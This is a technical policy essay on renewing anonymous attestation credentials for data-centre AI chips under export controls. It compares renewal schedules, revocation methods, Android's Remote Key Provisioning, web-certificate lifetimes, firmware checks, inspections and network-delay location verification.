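If the issuer publishes every chip's renewal for download, a chip can renew without identifying itself. But if the chip downloads only its own entry, the issuer still learns which entry it took, when and from where. Lapon, Kohlweiss and colleagues found in *Analysis of Revocation Strategies for Anonymous Idemix Credentials* that full anonymity requires every user to download the whole set of updates. The alternative is private information retrieval, a technique for fetching one entry from a database without revealing which one.

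Lapon and colleagues had national identity cards in mind, where the full set of updates could be too large for each cardholder to download. For AI chips, the set would be small. On the elliptic curve that the BBS draft uses, an update takes 112 bytes: 48 for the point A and 32 for each of the two numbers published with it. Updates for 100,000 chips would take up about 11 megabytes. A data centre could download the file once and pass it to every chip in the building, so the issuer would see only one download. Private retrieval would save bandwidth, but the issuer's server usually has to process the entire file for every query, so private retrieval makes sense only for much larger fleets.

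Lapon and colleagues also thought that in a large system where users fetch updates long before they need them, the risk of someone matching a separate download to a later showing might be negligible. The issuer would still learn which entries users were fetching.

### Dividing the issuer's work in two

Another approach keeps identified renewal but splits the work between two parties. One identifies the chip and decides whether it may renew, and the other signs the credential without learning which chip it is for.

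Privacy Pass allows this division between an attester, which checks the user's device or account, an issuer, which signs tokens, and a website, which accepts them. (Here "attester" means the party doing the checking, not the device that proves something about itself.) One organisation can fill all three roles, as in the first deployment of Privacy Pass. In that arrangement, Davidson and colleagues advise against any check that identifies the user, because one organisation would hold all the records. If three organisations fill the roles, the attester may see names and addresses, the issuer sees only what it needs to sign, and the website sees the token and the user's network address. The design depends on the three not pooling their records, but it provides no way to prevent them from doing so.

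For AI chips, the manufacturer might recognise the device key and an independent body might sign the credential. The manufacturer could still refuse chip 4,017 by not forwarding its request. Blind issuance already prevents the signer from recognising the credential later. The main gain from splitting the roles is that the signer does not know whose request it is handling, so it cannot use a special key or an odd date to mark a particular chip's credential. The manufacturer could also check that all chips were receiving the same key and date.

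But the signer has to trust the manufacturer's checks. If an attacker compromised those checks and obtained credentials for forbidden chips, verifiers could not tell those credentials from legitimate ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that websites then can no longer trust any of the issuer's tokens until someone fixes the fault.

### Android's Remote Key Provisioning

Google runs a divided renewal system for Android phones. Phones originally received their attestation keys in the factory. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, at least 100,000 devices had to share each key so that no key could identify a single device.

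Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, announced the replacement, called Remote Key Provisioning. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* gives the technical details. It works as follows:

1. In the factory, each phone generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google, while the private key stays in the phone's secure hardware.
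2. Once the phone is online, it generates new key pairs for attestation and asks Google's server for a random challenge.
3. The secure hardware signs a request that contains the challenge and the new public keys. The signature traces back to the permanent key through a chain of keys that the phone derives as it starts up.
4. Google checks the request, signs certificates for the new keys and sends them back.
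5. The phone stores the certificates and gives each app a different one. It repeats the process when they expire or the supply runs low.

The certificates generally last up to two months. Google can stop issuing them to phones that run software it knows to be compromised, and Bires says that helping such phones recover was one of two main reasons for the change. Under the old system, Google had to revoke the key, which could cut the owner off from services that relied on it. Now a phone can install a fix and request a new certificate. Google therefore already uses renewal as a checkpoint on consumer hardware, although it does so to enforce software security rather than export terms.

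Google divides the work between servers to protect privacy. The server that checks the phone's permanent key does not see the new attestation keys, and Bires writes that Google therefore cannot trace an attestation key back to a phone. Users must trust Google on this, since it runs all of these servers. GrapheneOS sends its users' requests through its own relay by default, which hides their network addresses from Google. The relay cannot decrypt the keys that pass through it.

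Android depends on this separation more than a BBS scheme would, because its certificates are ordinary ones and the signing server sees the public keys that the phone will later show to apps. If Google combined the two servers' records, it could work out which phone had made any given attestation. With blind signatures, the combined records would reveal only times, addresses and similar clues. An Android app can also recognise the same certificate for as long as the phone uses it, whereas a BBS credential looks different each time it is shown.

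Some information about individual phones remains available despite the separation. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* describes a field in each phone's certificates that gives the approximate number Google has issued to that phone in the past 30 days. Apps can treat an extremely high number as a sign of abuse. To fill in the field, Google has to keep a count for each phone, and any app that checks the field can spot a phone with an unusual count. If an AI chip needed only one credential a week, its issuer would not need such a counter.

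The change took longer than Google planned. Bires expected the system to become mandatory in Android 13. Google's current pages conflict on Android 15. *Key and ID attestation* lists the system as a requirement for all devices, while Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes it as optional. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this system.

In February 2026 Google began issuing certificates under a new root, the key at the top of the chain of signatures, and set 10 April as the date when remotely provisioned phones would start using only that root. According to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, the changeover has happened, and services without the new root now reject most modern Android phones. Older phones with factory keys remain on the old root, so anyone checking a certificate can tell which group a phone belongs to.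 This reveals little about an individual phone because both groups are large, but a similar change in a fleet of a few thousand AI chips could leave some chips in a group small enough to make them easier to identify.

Google has also kept its revocation list. Guidance from Android Developers says that apps should check every certificate against the list and that Google can now revoke the key of a single phone.

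### Private renewal and enforcement evidence

The more privately a chip renews, the less an exporter can ask of it first. The main options for an AI chip compare as follows:

| Renewal method | What the issuer sees | Fresh evidence from the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, one issuer | Chip, time, address and firmware | Yes |
| Identified, two parties | The recogniser sees all of these, the signer only an approved request | Yes, for the recogniser |
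| Published updates, each chip fetching its own | Entry, time and address | No |
| Published updates, whole file downloaded | That somebody took a copy | No |

The issuer can refuse a particular chip under all four, so the choice depends on where the grounds for refusal come from. If investigators find diverted chips through invoices and customs forms, published updates are enough, since the issuer doesn't need any information from the chips. If the exporter requires each chip to prove something before renewal, such as up-to-date firmware, the chip has to identify itself and respond. Download logs can't replace that response, because anybody can download any chip's entry.

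An exporter could give up the times and network addresses in the renewal record and lose little useful evidence. Honest owners can hide both by renewing the whole fleet through one gateway at a fixed hour, and a smuggler can do the same with a relay in an approved country. The data that the chip signs with its device key is the evidence worth keeping.

As a compromise, the issuer could publish updates every week, but only for chips that had passed an identified check in the past three months. It would then receive about four records a year from each chip instead of 52, and could still stop a chip's updates in any week if outside evidence arrived. But a chip could pass its check, change hands the next day and go on receiving updates for almost three months if nobody reported the transfer.

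## How often should a chip renew, and is a revocation list still needed?

An issuer that requires frequent renewal can cut off a chip sooner, but it collects more records and makes honest owners more dependent on its servers. Moving from weekly to daily renewal helps little with diverted chips, because investigators usually take much longer than a week to find them. A leaked key is more urgent, and verifiers may need a revocation list to reject it before its credential expires. That list can be very short if credentials expire quickly.

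### The length of the exposure window

Suppose a chip renews every R days and each credential lasts L days. The difference, G = L − R, is the grace period, the time left on the old credential when renewal falls due. If the issuer decides to revoke the chip t days after its last renewal, the chip can go on attesting for another L − t days. Since t lies between 0 and R, the exposure window is:

- at most L, or G + R, if the decision comes just after a renewal
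- at least G, if it comes just before the next one
- G + R/2 on average, if it is equally likely to come at any moment.

In the weekly scheme described earlier, a credential collected on Friday morning lasts ten days, so R is 7, L is 10 and G is 3.

More frequent renewal does not reduce exposure unless the issuer also shortens the credential's lifetime. With a ten-day lifetime, the average exposure is 6.5 days for a chip that renews weekly and 9.5 days for one that renews daily, because the chip that renews daily always holds a nearly new credential.

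For the same reason, the issuer should use fixed expiry dates rather than count the lifetime from each request. If the lifetime started at each request, the owner of a diverted chip could renew every hour and always hold a credential with almost its full lifetime left. With fixed dates, a second request in the same week produces a credential that expires on the same date as the first.

The formula leaves out two delays, one of which is the time between a customer's checks. If a customer checks a chip only once, at the start of a month-long training run, the credential's expiry a few days later has no effect until the customer checks again. Customers who want the benefit of a short lifetime have to repeat the check about as often as the credential expires.

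The other delay, D, is the time between the diversion or theft and the issuer's decision. On average, a diverted chip or stolen key stays usable for D + G + R/2 days.

### Three schedules for 100,000 chips

The table applies these formulas to a fleet of 100,000 chips:

| Renewal interval (R) | Lifetime (L) | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Outage tolerated (G) | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
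| 1 day | 3 days | 2.5 days | 3 days | 2 days | 36.5 million |
| 7 days | 10 days | 6.5 days | 10 days | 3 days | 5.2 million |
| 30 days | 37 days | 22 days | 37 days | 7 days | 1.2 million |

The longest outage a schedule can tolerate equals its grace period, because a chip may be due to renew just as the issuer's service fails. Suppose the service goes down at 6 p.m. on a Friday and returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. If renewals are spread evenly through the day, about 58,000 chips on the daily schedule will lapse, meaning their credentials will expire before they can renew. No chips on the weekly or monthly schedule will lapse. In a five-day outage, every chip on the daily schedule would lapse, along with about 28,600 on the weekly schedule, but none on the monthly one.

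Those figures assume that chips renew on different days. If the whole fleet shares one expiry date, an outage from Friday morning until after midnight on Sunday stops every chip. If the service fails on Saturday instead, chips that renewed on Friday keep running, so each chip should try to renew as soon as the new credential is available.

The issuer cannot extend the grace period for honest owners alone, because it does not know in advance which chips it will want to revoke. Each extra day of G lets the fleet keep running through another day of outage and adds a day to every exposure window.

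The schedules differ less in proportion once detection time is included. If investigators took 60 days to trace a diverted chip, it could attest for an average of 62.5 days on the daily schedule, 66.5 on the weekly one and 82 on the monthly one. Moving from monthly to weekly renewal would cut the total by about a fifth. Moving to daily renewal would cut it by a further 6%, but would require 31 million more renewals a year than the weekly schedule and give the issuer 365 dated records of each chip a year instead of 52.

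Weekly renewal therefore seems the best of the three schedules for an exporter mainly concerned with diversion. The case for it is weaker if detection takes years, as CNAS suggests it can. If detection takes one year, monthly renewal would lengthen the total time before a diverted chip stops working by only about 4% compared with weekly renewal, and the fleet could keep running for a week without the issuer.

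By contrast, if someone posts a stolen key online, the issuer might learn of it within hours, and nearly all the remaining exposure would then depend on the renewal schedule.

### Credentials issued in advance

Some data centres have poor or no outside connections, so an issuer could give their chips several credentials at once, each for a different period. If a chip receives k consecutive credentials that each last L days, the exposure window can be as long as k × L days. A chip with twelve weekly credentials could keep attesting for up to 84 days after the issuer decided to revoke it.

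A verifier would not detect this, because it would receive only a credential that expires at the end of the current week. To find out how quickly an issuer can revoke a chip, an exporter therefore has to ask how many credentials each chip can hold and how long each one lasts.

Published updates could avoid this problem. The issuer would compute each week's update shortly before the week began, and an isolated data centre could bring in the file on a disk. The exposure window would be no longer than for a connected site, but someone would have to deliver the file every week.

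### The cost of computing renewals

In 2011, the issuer's workload was a serious objection to revocation by expiry. Lapon and colleagues added several revocation methods to Identity Mixer, IBM's software for anonymous credentials, and timed them on the same laptop. In their version of expiry, the issuer published an update for each holder, which took 1.4 seconds to compute. One round of updates for the roughly ten million holders of Belgian identity cards would have taken about 160 days, so they judged the method impractical at that scale.

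A fleet of AI chips is much smaller. At the same speed, one of those laptops would take about 39 hours to renew the credentials of 100,000 chips, so two could have kept up with daily renewal.

The experiment also shows which party does the work under each method:

| Method | Time to show a credential | Work that grows with the system |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 0.8 seconds | None |
| Expiry, with the date hidden by a range proof | 4.2 seconds | Issuer: 1.4 seconds per valid credential |
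| Accumulator | 3.5 to 3.8 seconds | Holder: 0.02 seconds per credential revoked since its last update |
| List that the verifier checks | 1.0 second | Verifier: 0.003 seconds per revoked credential |
| Signed pairs of revoked numbers | 8.6 seconds | Issuer: 1.5 seconds per revoked credential |

The range proof takes most of the 4.2 seconds. If credentials share an expiry date and the holder discloses it, as in weekly epochs, showing one takes about as long as it does without revocation.

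These timings are now mainly of historical interest. The software was written in Java, and the paper mentions a C++ accumulator that took 1.5 milliseconds for a step that took 20 in Java. Identity Mixer also lacked the pairings that BBS signatures need.

Researchers have since measured newer schemes, though none of the tests described here used an AI chip. *Differential Trust* (2026) presents epoch-based credentials that use the same elliptic curve as the BBS draft. In its benchmarks, the issuer's share of blind issuance took about 1.7 times as long as the user's, but initial key generation accounted for most of the computation. *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes* compares privacy-preserving credentials, including ones based on BBS, on a desktop computer, a smartphone, a smartwatch and a cheap single-board computer. The paper describes the overhead of BBS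 as non-negligible, especially on mobile devices, but a data-centre server has much more computing power to spare than a watch.

Even if 100,000 chips each renewed daily, the issuer would handle only slightly more than one renewal a second. The choice of interval therefore depends much more on outages, privacy and detection time than on computing power.

### Lifetimes of web certificates

The certificates that identify websites are also becoming shorter-lived. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, limit new certificates to 200 days. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

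An issuer must normally revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its key was stolen, and within five days for misuse and several other problems. It must then publish an updated revocation list within 24 hours of the revocation. Revocation is optional for certificates that last seven days or less, a threshold that was ten days until March 2026.

A week is longer than 24 hours, but under the same rules a signed answer about a certificate's status can remain valid for up to ten days. A browser that relied on a stored answer could therefore keep accepting a revoked certificate for longer than a short-lived one would have lasted.

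Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under seven days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that revocation is unreliable, so many who rely on a certificate remain vulnerable until it expires, which can take 90 days. The short-lived certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because some customers have not fully automated renewal. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, which Let's Encrypt updated in July 2026, reports that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

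Certbot, a program that renews web certificates, builds in a grace period by renewing when a third of the lifetime remains, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. For a 160-hour certificate, R and G are therefore both 80 hours, so the average exposure is five days and the longest tolerable outage is just over three. An AI-chip issuer that copied this schedule would cut average exposure by a day and a half compared with the weekly schedule, but would have to handle about twice as many renewals.

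By the web's standard, the three-day credentials in the table would not need separate revocation. The ten-day ones would have been exempt until March 2026 but no longer are.

Web certificates are only a rough guide for AI chips, because the web's main difficulty is getting every browser to check for revocation. If a few cloud companies verified the chips, they could probably be required to check a list every time. The better argument for expiring chip credentials is that a revocation list is hard to reconcile with anonymity, a problem that ordinary web certificates do not have.

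### Lifetimes in European identity wallets

Designers of the European Union's digital identity wallets do face that problem. The wallets will let people store official identity data and present it to public and private services. Article 5 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2024) requires providers to revoke a person's identity data if the person asks or if the attestation of the wallet holding it is revoked. Providers must tell the person within 24 hours and publish the data's status in a way that preserves privacy, and they cannot reverse a revocation.

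Article 5 sets no maximum lifetime. The rules may still change. In February 2026, the Commission consulted the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) on a draft that would amend this regulation and three related ones, according to the EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft implementing regulation* (2026).

German planners have considered credentials so short-lived that they need no revocation. *Wallet Attestation*, from the interior ministry (BMI), describes two options for the attestation that shows a wallet is genuine. The wallet can use a new attestation for each transaction, with no need for revocation, or use one repeatedly, in which case providers must regularly check its status. BMI's *Status management* applies the same reasoning to identity data that the provider creates anew for each transaction.

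An AI chip could likewise request a new credential for each attestation, but an issuer and a verifier could then easily compare times and match each renewal to the attestation that followed moments later. The chip would also be unable to attest whenever the issuer's service was down.

The wallet rules also cover credentials that depend on other credentials. According to *Revocation chaining*, a wallet vendor's guide, an identity-data provider must check the status of the wallet's own attestations at least once every 24 hours, and must revoke the identity data if any of them is no longer valid. The service that receives the data checks only the data's status and does not receive the wallet's attestations.

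A verifier of anonymous chip credentials would be in a similar position, since it could not see NVIDIA's certificate for the device key. If NVIDIA revoked that certificate, the issuer would have to notice and refuse the next renewal. Without a revocation list, the issuer could not act between renewals, so it would gain nothing by checking NVIDIA's records more often than the chip renews.

### Revocations that cannot wait for expiry

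A revocation list is worth having when a few days of exposure could cause serious harm. For example, a thief might use a stolen secret and credential to pose as a genuine chip and receive a hospital's patient records. On the weekly schedule, the thief could continue for up to ten days after the issuer learned of the theft. Google has kept its revocation list for Android, where certificates can last up to two months.

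Diversion is less likely to justify the same urgency, given how long it takes to detect.

The issuer could cancel every credential at once by replacing its signing key or ending the current epoch early. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) compares this to rebooting the system and considers it suitable only for critical situations, such as the theft of an authority's secret key. Every honest chip would immediately need a new credential. At ten renewals a second, a fleet of 100,000 chips would take almost three hours to renew, and offline chips could not attest until they reconnected.

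To stop a single chip, the issuer needs a revocation list that works with anonymous proofs. One option is for the issuer to sort the revoked chips' numbers and sign each neighbouring pair. If chips 3,900 and 4,200 are revoked and no chip between them is, the issuer signs the pair (3,900, 4,200). Chip 4,017 can then prove that its number lies between the two numbers in a signed pair, without revealing its number or which pair it used. Chip 4,200 cannot do this, because its number does not lie strictly between any two neighbours.

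The proof stays the same size however long the list is, but it was slow in the 2011 test because it needs two range proofs. The issuer must also sign a new set of pairs each time it updates the list, so that a revoked chip cannot use an old pair.

The technical specifications for the EU's digital identity wallet include four methods for revoking anonymous credentials, some based on signed pairs and others on accumulators. In *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet*, Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tested all four with parameters from a working national identity scheme. They used a server for the party that manages the list and a smartphone for the holder and verifier. No method was best in every respect, so the choice for AI chips would depend on how often the list changed and which party could most easily do the extra work.

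With a long revocation list, protecting signatures against quantum computers could make them much larger and slower to generate. Jeudy and Sanders report that with 1,000 entries on the list, a recent post-quantum version of Enhanced Privacy ID produces signatures of about 11.8 megabytes and takes almost 90 seconds to generate each one. Their own design reduces this overhead by keeping the zero-knowledge part of the proof the same size however long the list is, though each entry still adds a short value to the signature.

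### How expiry keeps the list short

Once a revoked chip's last credential expires, verifiers will reject the chip based on the date alone, and the issuer can remove it from the revocation list. Each entry therefore needs to stay on the list only for that chip's exposure window.

Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, in *zkRevoke*, a 2026 paper on digital credentials, cite a revocation rate of 1% for web certificates. Nobody knows the rate for AI chips, but suppose the issuer listed 1% of its 100,000 chips each year, or 1,000. It would add about 2.7 entries a day. The average length of the list is that number multiplied by the average exposure:

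- about 7 entries with daily renewal
- about 18 with weekly renewal
- about 60 with monthly renewal.

If credentials never expired, the list would reach 5,000 entries after five years. At the 2011 speed of 3 milliseconds per entry, a verifier would need 15 seconds to check a chip against it, compared with about a twentieth of a second for 18 entries. *PRETTINESS* (2026), a design for managing personal credentials, assumes a million revoked tokens in its benchmark but notes that this may be too many if few credentials need urgent revocation before they expire.

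These averages might not hold after a large smuggling case. If an issuer listed all 2,400 chips from a shipment like the one that went through Malaysia, every verifier or chip would have to handle a much longer list for up to ten days. The issuer could avoid this by using the list only for leaked keys and refusing to renew the credentials of diverted chips.

### Group signatures with time-bound keys

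Cryptographers have studied this combination of expiry and a revocation list in group signatures, which are closely related to anonymous credentials. Any member of a group can sign on its behalf, and a verifier learns only that some member signed. The group's manager can usually identify the signer.

*Verifier-local revocation group signatures with time-bound keys* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2012) gives each member's key an expiry date. Verifiers can recognise a signature from an expired key with a fixed amount of computation, so the revocation list has to cover only members whom the manager removes early. This makes the list much shorter if most keys reach their expiry date and few are stolen.

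However, the security definition in that paper did not require expiry dates to be unforgeable, as Emura, Hayashi and Ishida (2017) pointed out in *Group Signatures with Time-Bound Keys Revisited*. A scheme could therefore satisfy the definition and still let a member sign after their key had expired. For AI chips, this flaw would defeat the purpose of refusing renewal. Emura and colleagues added the missing requirement and built a scheme that met it. Signing in their scheme takes a constant amount of computation, whereas in earlier schemes the amount grew with the number of binary digits in the date.

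Members in that scheme must download new information every period and prove in each signature that their key is still active. Sanders's *Improving Revocation for Group Signature with Redactable Signature* removes the downloads. At enrolment, the manager signs a row of values, one for each future period, with a zero for any period in which the member may not sign. To sign in a given period, the member hides the rest of the row and proves that the period's value is not zero. With one-day periods, a member could have a key that works only at weekends.

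The signatures are about 300 bytes long, less than half the size of those in the scheme by Emura and colleagues. But the public key is larger, at 191 kilobytes for 1,000 daily periods, or almost three years.

Sanders had prepaid public transport passes in mind. An exporter that issued a three-year key of this kind would have no chance to refuse renewal until it expired. The key would have the same effect as 1,000 daily credentials issued in advance, so the exporter would have to put every chip it wanted to stop on the revocation list. To keep renewal as a checkpoint, the exporter would have to limit each key to about a week, which would remove most of the scheme's main advantage.

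The list in these schemes also weakens privacy. To revoke a member, the manager publishes a token that lets verifiers recognise the member's signatures. In Sanders's version, a token works for only one period, so it does not expose earlier signatures. But Jeudy and Sanders point out that it still links the member's signatures within that period, and that the authority can trace every user without publishing anything. An AI-chip issuer with the same tracing power could identify any chip from its attestations, which blind issuance is meant to prevent. Signed pairs, or the proofs in Enhanced Privacy ID, avoid this because the issuer never needs a token for recognising an honest chip.

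### Using the list only where it is needed

Lapon and colleagues suggest including both an expiry date and the data for an accumulator in the same credential, so that each service can choose whether to check the date, the revocation list or both. A customer training a model on public data could accept any chip with a current credential. A hospital could also require proof that the chip was not on the latest list, and the chip would produce that proof only when asked.

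A customer with a long job might want to keep checking the chip's credential after the first attestation. Manimaran and colleagues designed a system in which the holder sends one proof that the verifier can check against new versions of the revocation list for a period the holder chooses. After that, the verifier can no longer tell whether the issuer has revoked the credential. The owner of an AI chip could set the period to match the length of the rental, so that a former customer could not keep monitoring the chip.

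An issuer could also start with expiry alone and add a list later. With weekly renewal, every chip in regular use would get a credential containing the hidden serial number within about a week, and the last credentials without it would expire a few days later.

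## What can an exporter or regulator check at each renewal?

At each renewal, the issuer can check evidence signed by the chip, such as a firmware report or a reply to a timed signal. The reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the sender. People have to supply the evidence of who owns the chip and whether its export terms allow its present use, because the chip can't detect either.

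The issuer also needs a rule for deciding whether to renew based on the evidence. For example, it might renew if the firmware is current, the ownership record names an approved buyer, and a location check in the past week places the chip in an approved country. If something is missing, it could refuse, grant a shorter credential or send an inspector. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed most of these checks to support export control in general. Using them to decide on a credential combines those proposals with the renewal scheme.

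### Firmware and signs of tampering

The firmware report is the easiest evidence to collect, because data-centre GPUs already produce one. The issuer can refuse versions with known flaws.

The issuer needs a signed statement of the chip's rollback counter as well as its version number, because the version number does not show whether the owner can go back to an older release. On many chips, this counter only goes up, and the chip will not start any release numbered below it. Suppose release 7 fixes a flaw that let owners falsify reports. A chip that runs release 7 but has its counter still set to 5 would pass a version check, and its owner could then reinstall release 6, which still has the flaw.

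Neither number helps to find a smuggled chip, since its new owner can install updates like anyone else.

Evidence of tampering is harder to get. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends making AI chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to alter one leaves a permanent trace. An inspector could look for the trace, or a sensor could record it in the chip's signed report. Finding a trace would be a strong reason to refuse renewal, but finding none is weaker evidence that the chip is unaltered, since a skilled attacker might have avoided leaving one. CNAS warned that companies do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS thought tamper-evidence could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally, and that later generations of chips should be fully tamper-proof.

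### Ownership records, inspections and declared use

The issuer can use a chip's device key to look up its serial number, and an ownership record should then show who is supposed to have the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. Smugglers can forge these records or hide behind obscure corporate structures, so the method works mainly against those of low to moderate sophistication.

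There are also fewer records after the first sale. NVIDIA and server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller's customers do, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has records of the total number of chips a buyer has received, but these do not show how many are still on site. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, and only data centres in a special approval programme have to keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

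An issuer could require each new owner to register before the chip's next renewal. Honest companies would probably comply, which would keep the record useful for legitimate resales, but a smuggler would leave the old owner's name in place.

Inspectors can check whether the chips are at their recorded location, but they too can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved filling a facility with non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

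The inspector could expose that kind of replica by having each sampled GPU sign a random number with its device key, which a dummy cannot do. The inspector would first disconnect the server from outside networks so that a GPU in another country could not respond in its place. The result would hold only for that day, because the owner could ship the chips the next morning. The issuer could give inspection results their own expiry date, such as six months.

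Declared use is the hardest claim to check. A firmware report covers the software that controls the chip, but not the customer's own program. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the declared use with public information about the customer's business, which might show that a customer claiming to be a film studio has never made a film. They also propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer.

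Who rents a chip has mattered more since November 2026, when BIS issued a rule to close what *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as a gap in the controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Centres already above that limit have until 17 February 2027. The article also cites a report in The Information that NVIDIA makes neoclouds, companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power, hand over customer lists before it allocates chips. An issuer could ask for an updated list at renewal, but it would still have to trust the cloud company to report its customers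 accurately.

Chips might eventually provide better evidence. CNAS describes chips that could prove how much computation a training run used, or which dataset, without revealing the data. An issuer could then test some declarations directly, though the hardware would first need the same hardening as the tamper protections.

### How network delay limits a chip's location

The chip can help to prove its own location by answering a timed signal:

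1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and reports the delay to the issuer.

No signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip:

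maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an export licence requires a chip to stay in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If the chip replies in 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of the server. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from the server, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, because light travels about one and a half times as fast through air or space. A cautious issuer would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond. This would raise the limit in this example to 900 km, which still excludes all of mainland China.

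Indirect cables, busy routers and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the delay, so they make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. If signing takes 4 of the 6 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 km away over fibre, but the server can subtract the signing time only if the chip definitely could not have signed faster.

A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but the issuer learns very little from a slow one. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of Singapore, including Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. To show that a chip is in the wrong country, the issuer needs a fast reply to a different server. If the same chip answered a server in Hong Kong within 5 milliseconds, it would have to be within 500 km of Hong Kong, and so could not be in Malaysia.

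GPS is more precise but less suitable, because its signals are too weak to penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that delay measurements would be hard to falsify and precise enough for export control. The signature prevents an owner from placing another computer near the landmark to answer for the chip, unless someone has extracted the device key.

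### Accuracy, cost and readiness

Two reports from September 2026 assess whether such checks are ready for use: the study by Avellar and Grunewald, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show which building a chip is in. If the owner moved it across Kuala Lumpur to a forbidden customer, the signal delay would hardly change. To reach 32 km accuracy with a single landmark server and a fibre link, the whole exchange would have to finish in about a third of a millisecond, so the server would have to be close by and the chip would have to sign very quickly.

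Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The chips already have the hardware to communicate with these servers, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that this would probably not be much work.

Cost estimates depend on what they include. The earlier IAPS paper estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", and its preferred system includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. These inspections may account for most of the difference because they need staff and travel.

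Avellar and Grunewald restrict their study to methods that could be in place within about a year. Their ratings include the following:

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
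| Returning random chips at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Network delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Declared use against line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of cloud capacity | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"Novel" means that nobody yet uses the method to verify exports, although the technology or legal framework for it exists. The high rating for network delay is therefore a judgement of its potential and isn't based on a record of catching smugglers.

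CSET also favours signals to landmark servers, supplemented by inspections. It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found this combination more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail chips in. (Avellar and Grunewald's rating for random returns suggests they are more optimistic about mailing chips in.) But CSET expects location checks mainly to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, and it warns of significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention.

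One limit Avellar and Grunewald identify is that a chip cannot respond to a location check while it is in transit or in a warehouse. Tying the check to renewal would make that gap less serious, because a chip that stayed switched off would miss its renewals and have to pass a location check before it got another credential.

CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose their own methods, then consider requiring particular ones after a test period. It also recommends that one central body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. A credential issuer would need much the same record. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, rather than the companies whose chips are being checked.

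Staffing limits how much BIS could do with the results. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close its resource gap. They therefore prefer checks that exporters or accredited auditors can carry out and would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and unexplained results.

### Operating licences tied to export terms

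In 2024, CNAS proposed making a chip's operation depend on evidence of this kind. Under its plan, a security module in each data-centre AI chip would check that the firmware was up to date and, where required, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from running. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as a software company renews a product key.

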